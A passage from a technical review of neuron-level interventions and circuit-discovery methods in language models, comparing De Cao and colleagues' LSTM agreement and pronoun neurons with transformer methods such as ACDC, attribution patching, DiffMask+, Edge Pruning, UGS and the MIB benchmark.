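| Neurons in at least half of every-step pronoun runs | 456, 670, 693, 1184, 1252 | 288, 456, 1184 |

The core agreement neurons, 79, 93, 498 and 630, appear in all single-step runs of both versions. The pronoun neurons changed much more. Neurons 193 and 208 appear in all single-step runs of the final paper but in none of the earlier ones, where 474 and 5 appeared in about half. Both versions used about five neurons and flipped well over 90% of the sentences. The final paper doesn't explain the change, but it looks as if more than one small group of neurons can switch the pronoun and the search settings influence which one the method finds.

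Some figures from the first version remain in the final text. The passage on the KL term gives single-step pronoun accuracy as 95.8% with the term and 98.6% without it, but the results table has 93.9% and 93.1%. The passage gives every-step accuracy as 100% in both cases, while the table has 99.9% and 98.3%. According to the passage, the term also makes the every-step search use more neurons, but in the table the number falls from 3.4 to 3.0 when the term is added. De Cao and colleagues still write that they found "an extra unit on average" compared with Lakretz's team. That made sense in the first version, when neuron 988 turned up in many runs. In the final results the search finds two neurons, the same number as the long-range number units Lakretz's team reported in 2019, but with neuron 79 in place of 988.

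### Sufficient neurons and necessary neurons

Flipping an answer shows that setting a group of neurons to the right values is enough to change the output, but not that the LSTM depends on those neurons for its normal answer. Testing that would require removing them and checking whether the LSTM still gets the verb right, and De Cao's team reports no such test.

The 2019 ablations fill part of the gap, but they identified different neurons from the new search. When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed neurons 79, 93, 498 and 630 one at a time, none stood out as 776 and 988 did. These four first-layer neurons could still be necessary as a group. Neuron 988 is necessary for some singular sentences, but the new search almost never selects it.

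Neuron 776 shows the difference within a single neuron. The LSTM can largely do without it on easy sentences, because the short-range neurons also encode the subject's grammatical number. Yet intervening on neurons 776 and 79 together flipped the LSTM's choice of verb form in 95.8% of a test set that seems to contain many such sentences, judging by the eight agreement examples plotted in the final paper, half of which have only adverbs between subject and verb. When set near the limits of their range, the two neurons evidently outweigh others that would normally be enough to determine the verb form.

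Experiments on transformers show that flipping a model's answer can do little to explain it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This made the first-step answer ("Simba") more likely than the second-step answer ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases. Using 12 random neurons instead never did so.

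Because there were only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. In the *Lion King* example, four neurons were enough for one of the models. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient, so neither was necessary. The pronoun lists in the LSTM could have changed for a similar reason, but the only evidence in that case is a comparison between two versions of a paper.

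A control with random neurons also can't show whether the model uses the selected neurons to tell one answer from another. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model chose between two capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random ones had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but not to tell one capital from another. The corresponding check for the LSTM's first-layer neurons would be whether their natural values differ between singular and plural subjects. De Cao's team shows these values for a few individual sentences but gives no averages.

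Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested necessity and sufficiency separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with eight billion parameters, they found six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They tried them on 8,000 passages that end in "an", drawn from ordinary text, and measured how far the prediction of the next word moved:

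- Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, so the model needs them.
- Zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers gave a median of only 0.053. The researchers kept the six, plus four that are active on a large share of all text, out of 86,016.
- Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

Sufficiency has a stricter meaning here than in the LSTM experiments. Here, the six neurons keep their natural values and still preserve the model's answer after almost everything around them is removed. In the LSTM experiments, the rest of the network keeps working, and the neurons reverse an answer when set to values trained to reverse it.

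### Do the neurons have any other role?

De Cao and colleagues end the final paper's abstract by claiming that the chosen neurons "do not play any other discernible role". They base this on the KL term, which penalizes changes to other predictions. Adding the term made little difference to accuracy or to the number of neurons, which they take as a sign that specialized neurons handle number and gender anyway.

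The results for single-step interventions fit this reading. The KL divergence is low even without the penalty, at 0.034 for agreement and 0.009 for pronouns, and adding the penalty does not change the averages. However, the values are low partly because of the set-up, since a change at one word cannot affect earlier predictions and the overwritten neurons soon return to normal.

The pronoun figure also suggests that the LSTM's original preferences were weak. If the average covers the five or so words of a sentence like "The ranger yelled because he", a divergence of 0.009 per word adds up to about 0.045 for the whole sentence. In the nurse example from Vig and colleagues, just making "he" as likely as "she" would produce a divergence of at least 0.08 at that one word, so the LSTM's typical choice must have been easier to overturn.

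The every-step results count against the claim. In these results, the penalty lowered the divergence by about a third, from 0.131 to 0.084 for agreement and from 0.176 to 0.117 for pronouns, while accuracy changed by less than two points. Without the penalty, the interventions were therefore changing predictions unnecessarily. For agreement, the average number of neurons changed stayed at exactly two, so the size of the side effects evidently depends on the values the neurons are set to as well as on how many neurons change.

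Those values are often extreme. Of the 28 values learned for neurons that appear in every run of a setting, 22 are at least 0.95 in size, close to the limit of 1. To reach 0.99 without intervention, a neuron would need a fully open output gate and a cell value of about 2.65. To turn plural into singular, the search sets neuron 776 to +0.99, although Lakretz and colleagues describe its activity between subject and verb as negative. The network may never enter such a state on its own, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about what the neuron does at ordinary values.

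The claim is also broader than its evidence, which comes from template sentences. The paper doesn't test the interventions on ordinary text, such as held-out Wikipedia articles. It doesn't test the agreement intervention on the pronoun sentences either, or the pronoun intervention on the agreement sentences, though this would have needed no new data.

Shilov and colleagues came closer to such a test. They searched ten million passages for cases in which a group of neurons was both necessary and sufficient, in their sense. The full group that includes the six "an" neurons met both conditions in 20,339 passages, 99.7% of which ended in "an". The neurons may still have other roles, because the search didn't count passages where they contribute without being sufficient. But it checked for specialization across many kinds of text, and the LSTM neurons have not had a comparable test.

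## Learned masks, patching and circuit discovery in transformers, 2023 to 2026

De Cao and colleagues' search finds neurons but doesn't show how they connect. Much of the related work on transformers since 2023 also looks for these connections. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that processes the vector at each word separately. Researchers treat these components as points in a graph, with an edge wherever the output of one feeds into the input of another. A circuit is part of this graph that carries out a task, and circuit discovery is the search for one.

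| Method | What it selects | Replacement value | Aim | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | neurons | learned constant | flip the answer | set |
| DiffMask+ | attention heads | counterfactual | flip the answer | set |
| ACDC | edges | usually counterfactual | preserve the answer | graph |
| Edge Pruning | edges | counterfactual | preserve the answer | graph |
| UGS | edges | counterfactual, average or learned constant | preserve the answer | graph |
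| DBM | neurons or other features | counterfactual | change the answer as a hypothesis predicts | set |
| DAS | directions | counterfactual | change the answer as a hypothesis predicts | set |
| Neuron attribution (2026) | MLP neurons | average | preserve the answer | graph |

Methods meant to change the model's answer replace the values of the components they select, while methods meant to preserve it replace the values of all the other components and check that the answer stays the same.

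### ACDC and attribution patching

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (automated circuit discovery) in 2023. It starts with the whole graph of connections between the model's components and tests the edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value, usually with the value from a counterfactual input. If the output hardly gets worse, ACDC deletes the edge; otherwise it restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

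Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in the same year, estimates the effect of every possible patch from one run on each input and one gradient calculation:

estimated effect = (counterfactual value − original value) × slope of the output with respect to that value

Syed and colleagues applied this to edges and kept the ones with the largest estimates. The formula extrapolates linearly from the original value, so it is inaccurate where the output curves between the two values. Later variants average the slope over several steps, as in integrated gradients. All of these methods score each edge separately, as the 2019 ablations did with neurons, and can miss edges whose effects are redundant.

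### DiffMask+, the direct successor

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, adapted differentiable masking to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and called the result DiffMask+. They used 5,083 profession sentences from Vig and colleagues' templates and paired each with a counterfactual that replaced a stereotypically female profession with "man" or a stereotypically male one with "woman". They trained the mask to find heads that change the predicted pronoun as much as possible when their values at the last word are replaced with those from the counterfactual sentence. They also penalized the number of heads selected and other changes to the output.

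The replacement values come from the partner sentence, so they push the model towards "he" after "nurse" and towards "she" after "doctor". A single mask can therefore work in both directions, whereas De Cao and colleagues had to train two interventions per task. Chintam and colleagues also list using one mask for the whole dataset as a change, which is new compared with the 2020 DiffMask, but the 2022 paper had already done it.

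Five of the ten heads that DiffMask+ ranked highest also appeared in the lists from mediation analysis and from ACDC, while four appeared in neither. This agreement is encouraging, but the three searches were not fully independent because they used the same sentences and the same kind of swap. Most of the heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers using different sentences. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference.

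They then retrained only the heads that DiffMask+ had selected, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The CrowS-Pairs bias test measures how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence in a pair, so 0.5 means no overall preference. Retraining the selected heads lowered this score from 0.58 to 0.55, while retraining ten random heads did not. On another test, WinoBias, retraining the selected heads made little difference, and retraining all of the last four attention layers worked better.

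The comparison with the other two methods is shaky. The results table gives identical figures on all seven measures for the mediation heads and the ACDC heads, although the reported overlaps imply that the two lists differ. One of the rows is probably a copying error.

### The argument over replacement values

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for counterfactual values, which is that patching only sets a component to values the model actually produces. A learned constant may be a value the model never produces, and many of those learned for the LSTM were close to the limits of ±1.

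Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reply that a realistic value can still disrupt the model's computation. They distinguish deletion, which removes a component's information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false information in its place. Suppose a head takes its value from "The man said that" while the model processes "The nurse said that". The model loses that head's information about the nurse and receives information about a man, which may clash with what the other heads still carry. This combination of values may never occur in practice, even though each value is natural. Counterfactual values can also leak information about the original input, since the two sentences share most of their words.

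Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, sets a component to the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the output with the component set to a and the original output

No replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant. Zero and the average are constants, and the expected loss from a randomly drawn value is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

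They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zeroing, 33% as much as using the average and 89% as much as using counterfactual values. Its ranking of components correlated at 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, higher than for any other method they tried. On this task, the choice between counterfactual values and the best constant has little effect on which single components look important.

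De Cao and colleagues also use gradient descent to find constant replacement values, but they choose them to change the model's answer rather than to do the least harm. Suppose a neuron is usually at 0.8 for plural subjects and −0.8 for singular ones. If both kinds are equally common, the least harmful constant is probably somewhere near zero, where the neuron pushes the model towards neither singular nor plural. To turn plurals into singulars, De Cao's search would push the constant towards −1. In Li and Janson's terms, this is deliberate spoofing. The loss from an optimal constant estimates how much the model's performance depends on the neuron, while a flipped answer shows how much influence the neuron can have.

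### Learned masks on edges

In 2024 Bhaskar and colleagues published Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. A transformer component normally reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Edge Pruning gives each term in that sum its own gate, which blends the original value with the counterfactual one. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the full model's. Unlike ACDC, Edge Pruning adjusts all the edges together, but it must store every component's output separately instead of one running total.

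Li and Janson developed another edge mask, uniform gradient sampling (UGS). Each edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. At each training step, its gate takes a random value between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise fully open or fully closed. Only the intermediate values supply a gradient. When θ is 0.5, a quarter of the sampled values are intermediate, compared with about two thirds for a Hard Concrete gate at its midpoint under the standard settings. This share shrinks towards zero as θ approaches 0 or 1, so the gates become binary without the extra constraint that De Cao and colleagues used. On the name-completion task, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss.

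Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on the same tasks and models. They tested circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, by setting everything outside the circuit to its counterfactual values and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The score below summarises the gap between circuit and model across all sizes, so 0 is best.

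| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, slopes averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On GPT-2, UGS performed as well as the best attribution methods. It needed too much memory to run on the larger models, Gemma-2 (two billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (eight billion), but attribution patching still ran on both.

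Exact patching did badly on Qwen, although it measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of changing many at once. The second reason resembles De Cao and colleagues' argument for searching over groups. But UGS searches over groups, and it was not the best method overall either.

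The benchmark doesn't settle which replacement values are best. With edge attribution patching on GPT-2, optimal constants scored 0.30 and counterfactual values scored 0.03, but the test uses counterfactual values, so it favours circuits found with them. Mueller's team also learned the constants beforehand, whereas Li and Janson learned them together with the circuit.

### Masks on neurons and on directions

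The other half of MIB includes desiderata-based masking (DBM), which is closer to the 2022 method. Mueller and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, among others, for DBM. The method learns which neurons in a hidden vector carry a particular piece of information. The researcher first writes a hypothesis about how the model works. For a multiple-choice question, the hypothesis might be that the model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position.

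To test whether the masked neurons carry the position of the correct answer, the researcher takes a question whose answer is in fourth place and patches in those neurons' activations from a question whose answer is in second place. If the neurons do carry the position, the model should now give the letter of the second option in the original question. Training adjusts the mask so that this happens as often as possible.

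Distributed alignment search (DAS) does the same with directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Researchers can also apply DBM to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The scores below are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over layers.

| Information sought | Model | DAS | DBM on neurons | DBM on autoencoder features | Whole vector |
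|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easy science questions | Gemma-2 | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in an addition | Gemma-2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

Masks on ordinary neurons usually scored lower than learned directions, but no worse overall than masks on autoencoder features. They also beat swapping the whole vector, which moves the answer's position and the answer itself together. The addition results were at chance, so either the model doesn't represent the carried digit or none of the methods can find it.

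Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that outside teams improved on these results. Three circuit submissions reached 0.02 on name completion in GPT-2. On multiple choice in Qwen, the best score improved from 0.05 to 0.04. The method that achieved this averaged three kinds of attribution patching with an Edge Pruning run that started from attribution scores. Learned masks thus remained useful for refining an estimate that takes less compute.

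In the other track, one team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the Llama score for continents from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, a weakness that probes also had.

### Agreement neurons in Llama

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their sentences resemble those in the LSTM studies. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have" rather than "has". They scored each MLP neuron by attribution, using a version of the gradient that treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers, and kept the neurons with the highest scores.

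About 100 to 200 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form. To test sufficiency, the researchers kept around 200 neurons at their natural values and set all other MLP neurons to their averages. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right form. To test necessity, they set the selected neurons to their averages instead, and the preference almost disappeared. Both tests used held-out sentences.

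Arora and colleagues found that a circuit built from activations inside the MLP, just after its non-linear step, needs about a hundred times fewer neurons than one built from the MLP's outputs. They partly attribute earlier studies' conclusion that neurons make poor units for circuits to where those studies measured them.

The 200 neurons for agreement in Llama and the five in an LSTM can't be compared directly, because the two papers count neurons differently. Arora and colleagues count a neuron again at each word where it matters. One neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so it counts three times. De Cao and colleagues count a neuron once even if they overwrite it at every word. Llama also has 458,752 MLP neurons at each word, or over two million across a five-word prompt. Its circuit has about 35 times as many neurons as the LSTM's single-step group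 of 5.7, but as a share of the available neurons it is about 50 times smaller.

The tasks differ even more than the counting. The Llama neurons have to preserve the answer while the other MLP neurons stay at their averages, whereas the LSTM neurons only have to change it. Changing an answer can take very few neurons in Llama too. Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". By scaling a single neuron, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

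### Node masks and the objections to them

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, again applied Hard Concrete masks to individual neurons. They train gates for blocks, attention heads and single neurons together, and give components outside the circuit counterfactual values. Masking components instead of edges saves memory. Their search on GPT-2 used 6.3 gigabytes and took 350 seconds, compared with 33.4 gigabytes and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. It also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40-gigabyte graphics card.

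One of Haider and colleagues' tasks was to complete "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". Their search removed 91% of the neurons in the first layers of GPT-2's MLPs, and the remaining circuit still chose the right pronoun 98% of the time. That leaves about 3,300 neurons in those layers alone, far more than the handful that could switch a pronoun in the LSTM. The circuit was smaller than Edge Pruning's but reproduced the model's output less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.337 against 0.070. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't show which of the remaining components exchange information.

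A more basic worry is that pruning with learned masks may build a solution the full model doesn't use. Haider and colleagues raise this concern about replacing the values of removed components with zeros or averages, and cite earlier work that found capable subnetworks inside networks with random weights. They argue that counterfactual values make such a solution harder to build, because these values push the model towards the wrong answer. But a search over some 55,000 gates could still find components whose removal causes errors that happen to cancel out.

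Limited training data can hide differences between a circuit and the full model. Suppose that in every training sentence the second noun differs in number from the subject, as in "the boys near the car". A circuit that gives the verb the opposite number from the second noun would score perfectly, even if the full model uses the subject's number. Testing on "the boys near the cars" would expose the difference. Another check is to ablate random subsets of the discarded components, which would disrupt any cancellation that depends on ablating all of them at once.

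Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the practice of finding one circuit per dataset. They ran circuit discovery in a Llama model on a mixture of addition problems and a task about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. A researcher could not have told from the mixed circuit's high scores that it combined two mechanisms.

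A circuit found on one variant of a task also may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and compared the circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. They propose first grouping the examples by their attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group.

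These experiments used attribution and patching, but learning one mask for a whole dataset depends on the same assumption. De Cao and colleagues' agreement data probably mixes two mechanisms, since the LSTM can use its short-range neurons when only adverbs separate the subject and verb but needs its long-range neurons after a second noun. Training a separate mask on each kind of sentence would show whether the neurons found for the whole dataset belong to both mechanisms or are a blend of the two.
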